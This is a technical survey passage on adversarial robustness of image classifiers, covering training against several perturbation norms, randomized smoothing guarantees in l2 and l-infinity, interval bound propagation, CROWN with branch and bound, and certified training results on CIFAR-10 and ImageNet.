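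In Tramèr and Boneh's data model, whether ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness conflict depends on the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 2 allows every perturbation that an ℓ1 budget of 2 allows, so no classifier can be robust to both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, a classifier can resist both. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, and the classifier follows the strong feature when its size is at least 0.89 and the average of the weak features otherwise. The ℓ∞ attack moves the strong feature by at most 0.11, so accuracy stays at 95%. The ℓ2 attack can push the strong feature below 0.89 but can't reverse it, and the remaining budget is too small to reverse the weak features reliably, so accuracy is about 93%.

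Tramèr and Boneh tested for a trade-off on real images by training CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks reached 66.2% under ℓ1. Their best network trained against both reached 65.7% and 62.5%, and classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks. Without a trade-off, that last figure could have been as high as 66.2%. The network trained against both had 100% accuracy on its training data, so it failed to generalise fully to new images. Tramèr and Boneh did not test ℓ2 on CIFAR-10.

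### Training against several norms

The simplest way to train for several norms is to run a separate attack in each norm during training. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on either the attack with the highest loss for each image or the average loss over all the attacks. With three norms, both approaches take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini et al., 2019) combines the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent. At each iteration, the method tries a step for each norm from the current perturbation, projects each result back into that norm's budget, and continues from the result with the highest loss. A step for one norm can therefore build on an earlier step for another, which can't happen when the attacks run separately. The method computes one gradient per iteration for all the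 norms, so training takes about twice as long as for a single norm.

Croce and Hein save more time by leaving out ℓ2 attacks. If a linear classifier withstands two perturbations, it also withstands any weighted average of them, because its score is linear in the perturbation. Averages of permitted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations include every ℓ2 perturbation up to a length of about √(ε₁ε∞), where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two budgets. For budgets of 12 and 8/255, this length is about 0.6, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Without averaging, the permitted perturbations include every ℓ2 perturbation only up to a length of 0.22.

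The rule worked well in practice, even though networks are not linear. Croce and Hein's method, extreme norms adversarial training, runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch, and more often chooses the norm in which the network currently makes more errors. When they varied the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets but kept their product constant, robustness in ℓ2 barely changed.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 from the first cross-test. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in all three norms.

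| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| One random norm per batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Average of the three losses | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst of the three losses | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
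| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| Extreme norms (ℓ1 and ℓ∞) | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training on the largest of the three losses gives a network within 2.4 points of the one trained only against ℓ∞ and 2.7 points of the one trained only against ℓ2. The larger drops are in ℓ1 robustness, by 11 points, and in clean accuracy. At these budgets, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness conflict only slightly on CIFAR-10.

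The ℓ∞ specialist's union accuracy of 6.3% is due entirely to its weakness in ℓ1. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 alone, its union accuracy must lie between 23.8% and 48.1%, given its scores in each norm and its clean accuracy. It is probably near the top of that range, because Tramèr and Boneh found that most images were robust either to every type of perturbation or to none. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores, which for this network would be 53.9%, above the 48.1% maximum for its true union accuracy.

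### Fine-tuning and newer methods

Extreme norms training also works as a quick way to fine-tune a network that already resists attacks in one norm. Three passes through CIFAR-10 raised the union accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with an ℓ1 budget of 255, one pass raised the union accuracy of the XCiT-S transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%. Its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.3%, its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.4%, and its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

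*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and chooses between them for each image. It reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for multi steepest descent.

*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The first set is 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Its ℓ2 budget already includes every ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255, so the ℓ∞ test adds nothing. The second set, with 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ2, tests both norms because each budget includes perturbations that the other excludes.

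## What does randomized smoothing guarantee in ℓ2 and in ℓ∞?

Randomized smoothing can certify an ℓ2 radius around an image for a network of any size. The ℓ∞ radius it certifies is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For the same ℓ2 radius, a confident prediction on CIFAR-10 is safe against changes of about 5/255 to every value, while one on ImageNet is safe against changes of less than 1/255. Theorems from 2020 show that changing the shape of the noise can't increase the ℓ∞ radius much unless the guarantee uses more information about the classifier.

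### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary network, the base classifier. To classify an image x, they add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, record the class the network predicts, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the class the network is most likely to predict under this noise. Two earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for the same procedure.

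The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while the guarantees cover perturbations of length around 1. Because the noisy copies look nothing like ordinary training images, Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same amount of noise.

Smoothing works because a small shift of the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of votes for each class also changes only slightly. Let p be the share for one class, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ. As a function of the image, Φ⁻¹(p) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. For σ = 0.5 this bound is 2, whereas the layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet's scores was about 793,000.

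### Why the guarantee is an ℓ2 ball

Suppose the base classifier assigns a share p of the noisy copies to class A, with p above one half, and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The guarantee uses nothing about the base classifier except p, so it must hold for the worst classifier with that value of p.

To find this classifier, compare how likely a noisy copy z is after the shift and before it. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities is

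exp(δ · (z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

The ratio depends on z only through δ · (z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. The shift moves probability from points on the other side to points further in that direction. Class A loses the most votes if it occupies the points that lose the most probability, so the worst case is a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to δ.

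Along any single direction, the noise is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to contain a share p of the noisy copies, its boundary must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards that boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so class A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below the certified radius

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

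The direction of δ has dropped out because the noise is the same in every direction.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 can lower class A's share to 91% at worst, and one of length 1 can lower it to 63%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't justify a radius larger than R. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a half-space classifier with the same p whose smoothed answer changes. The guarantee therefore covers exactly an ℓ2 ball of perturbations. If the runner-up class has a share of at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In practice, Cohen and colleagues set q to 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p).

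For a two-class linear classifier, the formula is exact because smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and R equals the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the smoothed classifier's true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues describe a classifier whose input is a single number and whose output is −1 inside one interval and +1 everywhere else. If the interval is narrow enough, adding noise to any input gives a number outside it more than half the time, so the smoothed classifier outputs +1 whatever the perturbation. But at the centre of the interval, p can be barely above one half, which makes R almost zero.

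### Sampling costs and the largest possible radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p from this count, with a probability of at most α = 0.001 that the bound is too high.
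4. If the bound is above one half, report the candidate and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If the classifier assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies to the candidate class, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.145 instead of 1.163. Unlike a deterministic proof, this guarantee is statistical, and up to 0.1% of attempts to certify an image could give a radius that is too large.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n) instead of 1, so the radius can't exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). This limit is 3.8σ with 100,000 samples and about 4.35σ with a million. Certifying larger radii in practice requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The table gives the results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

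| σ | Largest possible ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, the figure that *RRISE* (2026) gives. Predicting a class without a radius took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, using 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25. These predictions were right on 65% of images, and the procedure abstained on 12%. An attacker can exploit the abstentions with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

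Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation needed for certification. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions once, so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. Conformal calibration like this usually gives a guarantee that holds on average over images like those used for calibration, which is weaker than a separate failure probability for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around the image. It reports nearly tenfold faster certification and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

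### Converting the radius to ℓ∞

Since ‖δ‖₂ is at most √d · ‖δ‖∞, a guarantee with ℓ2 radius R also holds within ℓ∞ radius R/√d. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the ℓ2 radius is 1.16, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76/255 on ImageNet. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so the ℓ∞ guarantee on ImageNet covers no altered image that such a file can store. The ℓ2 guarantee still covers larger changes to a few pixels.

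Certifying the usual ℓ∞ budgets requires ℓ2 radii of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 (for 8/255) and 6.1 on ImageNet (for 4/255). At p = 0.99, these radii require noise with σ = 0.75 and σ = 2.6, respectively. On ImageNet, σ has to be at least 1.6 even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, but the largest σ that Cohen and colleagues used was 1.0.

Smoothing does better at small ℓ∞ budgets on small images. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.435. Clean accuracy was 78.8%. The best non-smoothing method in their comparison certified 54.0%.

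### How much noise an ℓ∞ guarantee needs

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly natural guarantees in other norms. Blum and colleagues proved that for ℓ∞, any suitable noise has to grow with the size of the image. They asked for noise that works for every base classifier: whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than t, no perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget ε may change the answer. Their proof has five steps:

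1. A permitted shift can change the probability that the noise falls in any given region by at most t. If it changed some region's probability by more, one could build a base classifier from that region whose top class leads by more than t at x but loses its lead after the shift.
2. In one dimension, if a shift of length s has so little effect, no interval of length s can contain more than a share t of the noise. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/t such intervals, so its typical size is at least of order s/t.
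3. An attacker can change every pixel value by +ε or −ε, which is a shift of ℓ2 length ε√d. Along each of these directions, the noise must have a typical size of order ε√d/t.
4. Many of these directions are at right angles to one another. If v is a pattern of +1s and −1s, then (v, v) and (v, −v) are perpendicular patterns of twice the length, and repeating this doubling gives d perpendicular directions when d is a power of two. For other values of d, the proof uses the largest power of two below d. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared sizes of the noise along these directions add up, so the average variance per pixel value is at least ε²d(1 − t)/(800t²).
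5. The noise can't be confined to a few pixels. If one removes the noisiest value, the same argument applies to the remaining d − 1. Repeating this shows that at least 99% of the values need a variance of order d.

For an ℓp budget with p above 2, the longest permitted shift has an ℓ2 length of ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), so the noise variance per value must grow as d^(1 − 2/p). This is √d for ℓ4 and d for ℓ∞. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the noise doesn't have to grow.

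The variance Gaussian noise needs grows at the same rate, so the rate in the theorem can't be improved. But the constant is very loose. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a lead of t = 0.5, the theorem requires a standard deviation of only about 0.09, while Gaussian noise needs 2.6, so the theorem doesn't rule out a much better kind of noise for images of that size.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, obtained tighter limits by assuming that the noise is independent across pixels, with the same symmetric distribution in each. They considered a base classifier that uses only the sum of the pixel values. Adding ε to every value moves the sum by εd, while the noise gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ√d. The largest ε that can be certified is therefore of order σ/√d. For a vote share of p = 0.99, their upper bound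 is 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d. At that vote share, with σ = 0.5, no noise of this kind can certify more than 2.3/255 on ImageNet.

Some noise gives much weaker ℓ∞ guarantees than Gaussian noise. For noise drawn uniformly from an interval around zero, Kumar and colleagues' limit on the certified ℓ∞ radius is 3.5σ/d, however one-sided the vote. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, that is 0.14/255. The limit is this small even though uniform noise fills a cube, which is also the shape of the ℓ∞ budget.

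Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found that cube-shaped noise suits ℓ1 rather than ℓ∞. On ImageNet, uniform noise gave 42% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 2, compared with 26% for the previous best method. For ℓ∞, the ideal shape in high dimension is close to a sphere, and spherical noise did better than cubical noise in their CIFAR-10 tests. They also proved that if some classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at distance 1 after the noise is added, the vote share alone can't certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than order 1/√d. This limit holds even if the noise varies from image to image.

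The three papers agree that, with a fixed amount of noise per pixel, an ℓ∞ radius based only on vote shares shrinks as 1/√d. Gaussian noise gives a radius within a constant factor of the best possible, so certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best this kind of guarantee allows.

### Can larger images tolerate the extra noise?

Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise will eventually obscure the image, but this depends on how much noise a large image can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues point out that people can still recognise a hummingbird in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with noise that makes it hard to recognise at 56 by 56.

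They also proved a version of this argument. Suppose a smoothed classifier for small images uses noise with standard deviation σ. To classify an image with twice as many pixels per side, one can add noise with standard deviation 2σ, average each 2 by 2 block, and apply the small classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the small classifier still receives noise with standard deviation σ. It gives the same answer, and the certified ℓ2 radius doubles. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. So if the larger image is only a finer version of the smaller one, the noise variance can grow in proportion to d, as Blum and colleagues' theorem requires.

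Blum and colleagues' own experiment fits this argument. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. Enlarging an image adds no detail, though, so this is the most favourable case.

The condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem is also stricter than a classifier of photographs needs. The noise has to leave two images distinguishable even if they differ only in one pixel value, black in one and white in the other, because they are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.

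ImageNet photographs are not enlarged CIFAR-10 images, however. Matching the ℓ∞ radius that σ = 0.5 gives on CIFAR-10 would require σ = 3.5 on ImageNet. Averaging 7 by 7 blocks of pixels would reduce the noise to σ = 0.5, but the classifier would then have to choose among 1,000 classes from a 32 by 32 image. The clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers already fell from 57% at σ = 0.5 to 44% at σ = 1.

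For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, a 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues on the certified ℓ2 radius stays at about 5σ in any high dimension. The bound multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise, and that radius is about σ√d, so the √d cancels. Some researchers argue that the certified ℓ2 radius shrinks with dimension too, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites this bound as support. The paper's graph of the bound falls as d grows because it sets σ to 1/√d, which reduces the noise.

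For a fixed σ and vote share, the ℓ2 radius doesn't depend on dimension. The vote share itself can change with dimension, and the evidence favours larger images. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images and only 22% of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. The base classifiers differed, so image size may not be the only reason.

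### Using more information about the classifier

The limits apply to guarantees that use only the vote shares under one kind of noise. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the vote under a second noise distribution, which can rule out the worst case. For example, if a base classifier has p = 0.99 at σ = 0.5, the worst case is a half-space whose boundary is 1.16 away. With that half-space, the top class would get only 88% of the votes at σ = 1. If it gets 95% with the real classifier, the classifier can't be that half-space, so its true radius is larger than 1.16.

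Li and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call mild, their method can certify an ℓ2 radius of order √d. Dividing by √d would give an ℓ∞ radius that doesn't shrink as images grow. The result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because it assumes that the base classifier behaves well under both kinds of noise, and those theorems don't. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling as the only approach so far that has proofs and might solve the dimension problem.

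Yang and colleagues mention an older method that computes many more statistics of the base classifier but is about 100 times slower than using the vote share alone. They also note that their theorem covers only two classes. Guarantees for many classes might in principle avoid the theorem's limit, but current methods compare only the top two classes, so the limit applies to them too.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

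Blum and colleagues suggested compressing images before smoothing them. Xia and colleagues instead split each image into two smaller ones. One sub-image contains the two pixels on one diagonal of every 2 by 2 block, and the other contains the remaining two. Each sub-image has its own noise and base classifier, and the final answer is the class with the highest average vote share.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the vote shares for the top class in the two sub-images. A perturbation with ℓ2 lengths a and b in the two halves lowers Φ⁻¹(p₁) by at most a/σ and Φ⁻¹(p₂) by at most b/σ. The average share stays above one half as long as the sum of the two values stays positive, so an attacker needs a + b to be at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). For a given sum, the whole perturbation, of length √(a² + b²), is shortest when a and b are equal. The certified radius is therefore

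R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both vote shares are 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.64, which is √2 times the 1.16 from ordinary smoothing. But each base classifier receives only half of the pixels, which tends to lower its vote share. For a linear classifier whose signal is spread evenly over the image, this loss exactly cancels the gain. Dual smoothing helps only if the vote shares fall less than they do in this linear case, for example because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

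Xia and colleagues reduced the noise by a factor of about √2, which keeps the radius the same for a given vote share. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2%, though part of the gain could come from using two networks and twice as many noisy samples.

### Certified accuracy in ℓ2

Better base classifiers also raise certified accuracy. Consistency training makes the network's predictions more similar across noisy copies of the same image. Diffusion denoising uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before the image goes to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the base classifier can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a network.

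Xia and colleagues compared these methods using one classifier architecture per dataset, so the figures below are not the best reported. Each entry uses whichever of two noise levels gave the better result at that radius.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 75.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
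| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoising | 83.3% | 57.8% | 31.8% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10, dual smoothing with consistency training | 77.8% | 59.2% | 37.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, noise training | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency training | 64.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoising | 66.8% | 46.2% | 31.2% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet, dual smoothing with consistency training | 69.2% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 35.2% |

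Diffusion denoising did much better than noise training on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on ImageNet, at least with the ResNet-50 used here. The ImageNet figures come from only 500 images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Xia and colleagues also report 67.9% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 for dual smoothing with diffusion denoising. Their theorem doesn't support this figure, because its proof assumes that each classifier depends only on its own half of the image. To denoise more effectively, they first recombine the two noisy halves, so a perturbation of one half can affect both classifiers.

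These certified accuracies are far below the robust accuracies measured with attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the leading network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 84.97%, compared with 59.2% certified in the table. The gap is wider in ℓ∞. Certifying an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At that radius, the results of Xia and colleagues with consistency training imply a certified accuracy between 17.4% and 26.7%, while the best robust accuracy measured with attacks at 8/255 is about 74%.

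## How can robustness in ℓ∞ be proved?

One way to prove robustness in ℓ∞ is to compute limits on what each layer can output when every pixel value may change by up to ε. Another is to build the network from parts that can't enlarge an ℓ∞ change. On CIFAR-10, such methods prove robustness for up to 65% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 40% at 8/255. Both methods require training the network so that its robustness can be proved, which lowers its accuracy. The second method is easier in ℓ2, where it now works on ImageNet.

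### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside the network with a lower and an upper bound. Take an image of two pixel values, x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so each value can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the correct class leads the other class by 0.25 − h₁ − h₂. On the unaltered image both units output 0, so the lead is 0.25. IBP bounds the lead in three steps:

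1. x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 and 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Likewise, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. The lead lies between 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15 and 0.25.

The lower bound of −0.15 doesn't prove the prediction robust, because it isn't positive. The prediction is robust anyway. h₁ reaches 0.2 only if x₂ is 0.6, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only if x₂ is 0.4, so they can't both reach 0.2 at once, and the lead never falls below 0.05. IBP misses this because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't account for the fact that both depend on the same pixels.

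The first step is exact because it follows the dual-norm rule for linear scores. The bounds become loose at the second layer and looser with depth. If each unit has 1,000 inputs with random weights of typical size 1/√1,000, a single layer can widen the intervals about 25 times.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

CROWN, a linear relaxation method, keeps track of the shared pixels. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If a unit's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then

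αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line is (z + 0.2)/2 for both units. Adding the two lines gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 0.2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2 = x₁ − 0.3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do under IBP. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, the sum is at most 0.3 and the lead is at least −0.05. This bound is closer to the true minimum of 0.05, but it is negative, so it still does not prove robustness.

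Branch and bound finishes the job by splitting the problem according to whether a unit's input is positive or negative. Within each case that ReLU is exactly linear:

- If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.2.
- If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2.
- If both are positive, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2.

The lead is at least 0.05 in every case, so the prediction is proved robust. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bounds and uses a second set of numbers, β, to account for the conditions that define each case.

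With k undecided units, a verifier may have to check up to 2^k cases, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying one method's selected CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours and led to the same choice of best networks.

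### Training networks to be provable

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but that the verifier fails to prove robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (Alessandro De Palma, 2026) compared such networks with certifiably trained ones of the same seven-layer design. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image. Certified accuracy in this table covers the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images.

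| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

Certified training computes bounds during training and penalises the network when they are poor. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that IBP is good enough for this, because a network can adapt until its intervals are tight. Training with tighter relaxations, such as CROWN's, usually gives worse networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites one explanation, which is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so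 harder to minimise.

Training on IBP bounds alone makes the network too cautious, because it pays for perturbations that can't occur. In the example, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)). An attack that finds the worst pixel values gives a lead of 0.05 and a loss of 0.67, whereas the IBP bound of −0.15 gives a loss of 0.77. Recent methods aim between the two:

- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average, (1 − α) times the attack loss plus α times the IBP loss. With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.68.
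- **SABR** runs IBP on a smaller box around the point that the attack found. If the attack finds (0.6, 0.6) and the box is half the full width, both pixels range from 0.5 to 0.6. The lower bound on the lead is then −0.05 and the loss is 0.72.

Neither loss is a valid bound on the worst case, but the proofs still hold because a verifier checks the trained network over the full budget. The weight α strongly affects both clean and certified accuracy. As Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

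Two newer methods also learn from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the teacher's predictions. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the methods in the first four rows.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
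|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

The newer methods gained about nine points of certified accuracy over plain IBP at 2/255, but only half a point at 8/255, which is no larger than the variation Kaulen and colleagues saw between training runs. The scores are somewhat inflated, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method's results at 2/255 got worse.

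### What intervals cannot prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that interval bound propagation (IBP) can fail to prove robustness even on three points. Suppose the points lie on a line and their labels alternate. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify every input correctly up to the halfway points between neighbours, but there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove this at every radius short of halfway.

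They proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. If neighbouring points are 2 apart, the largest possible robustness radius is 1. For a smaller radius r, IBP can't prove that such a network is robust at every point if there are at least 2/r + 5 points. When r is 0.5, nine points are enough for IBP to fail.

Mirman and colleagues offer these results as an explanation for the low certified accuracy on real images. The three-point theorem explains this accuracy poorly, because it concerns regions that almost touch. On CIFAR-10, the halfway radius is about 27/255 based on the class separation Yang and colleagues measured, more than three times the 8/255 budget. An earlier theorem shows that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. Such networks may therefore exist for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even if training doesn't find them.

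### Why limiting sensitivity is easier in ℓ2

The Lipschitz-based certified radius was uselessly small for AlexNet, but it becomes useful if the network's constant is kept small, and computing it takes only one pass through the network. In ℓ∞, the √2 in the formula becomes 2. Designers usually give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product for the whole network is also at most 1. The value 1 is a convention, because multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the lead and the constant by 10, so the radius stays the same. *LiST* (2026) therefore counts the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores, as part of the constant.

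For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the ℓ2 constant is the largest singular value of W. The ℓ∞ constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W.

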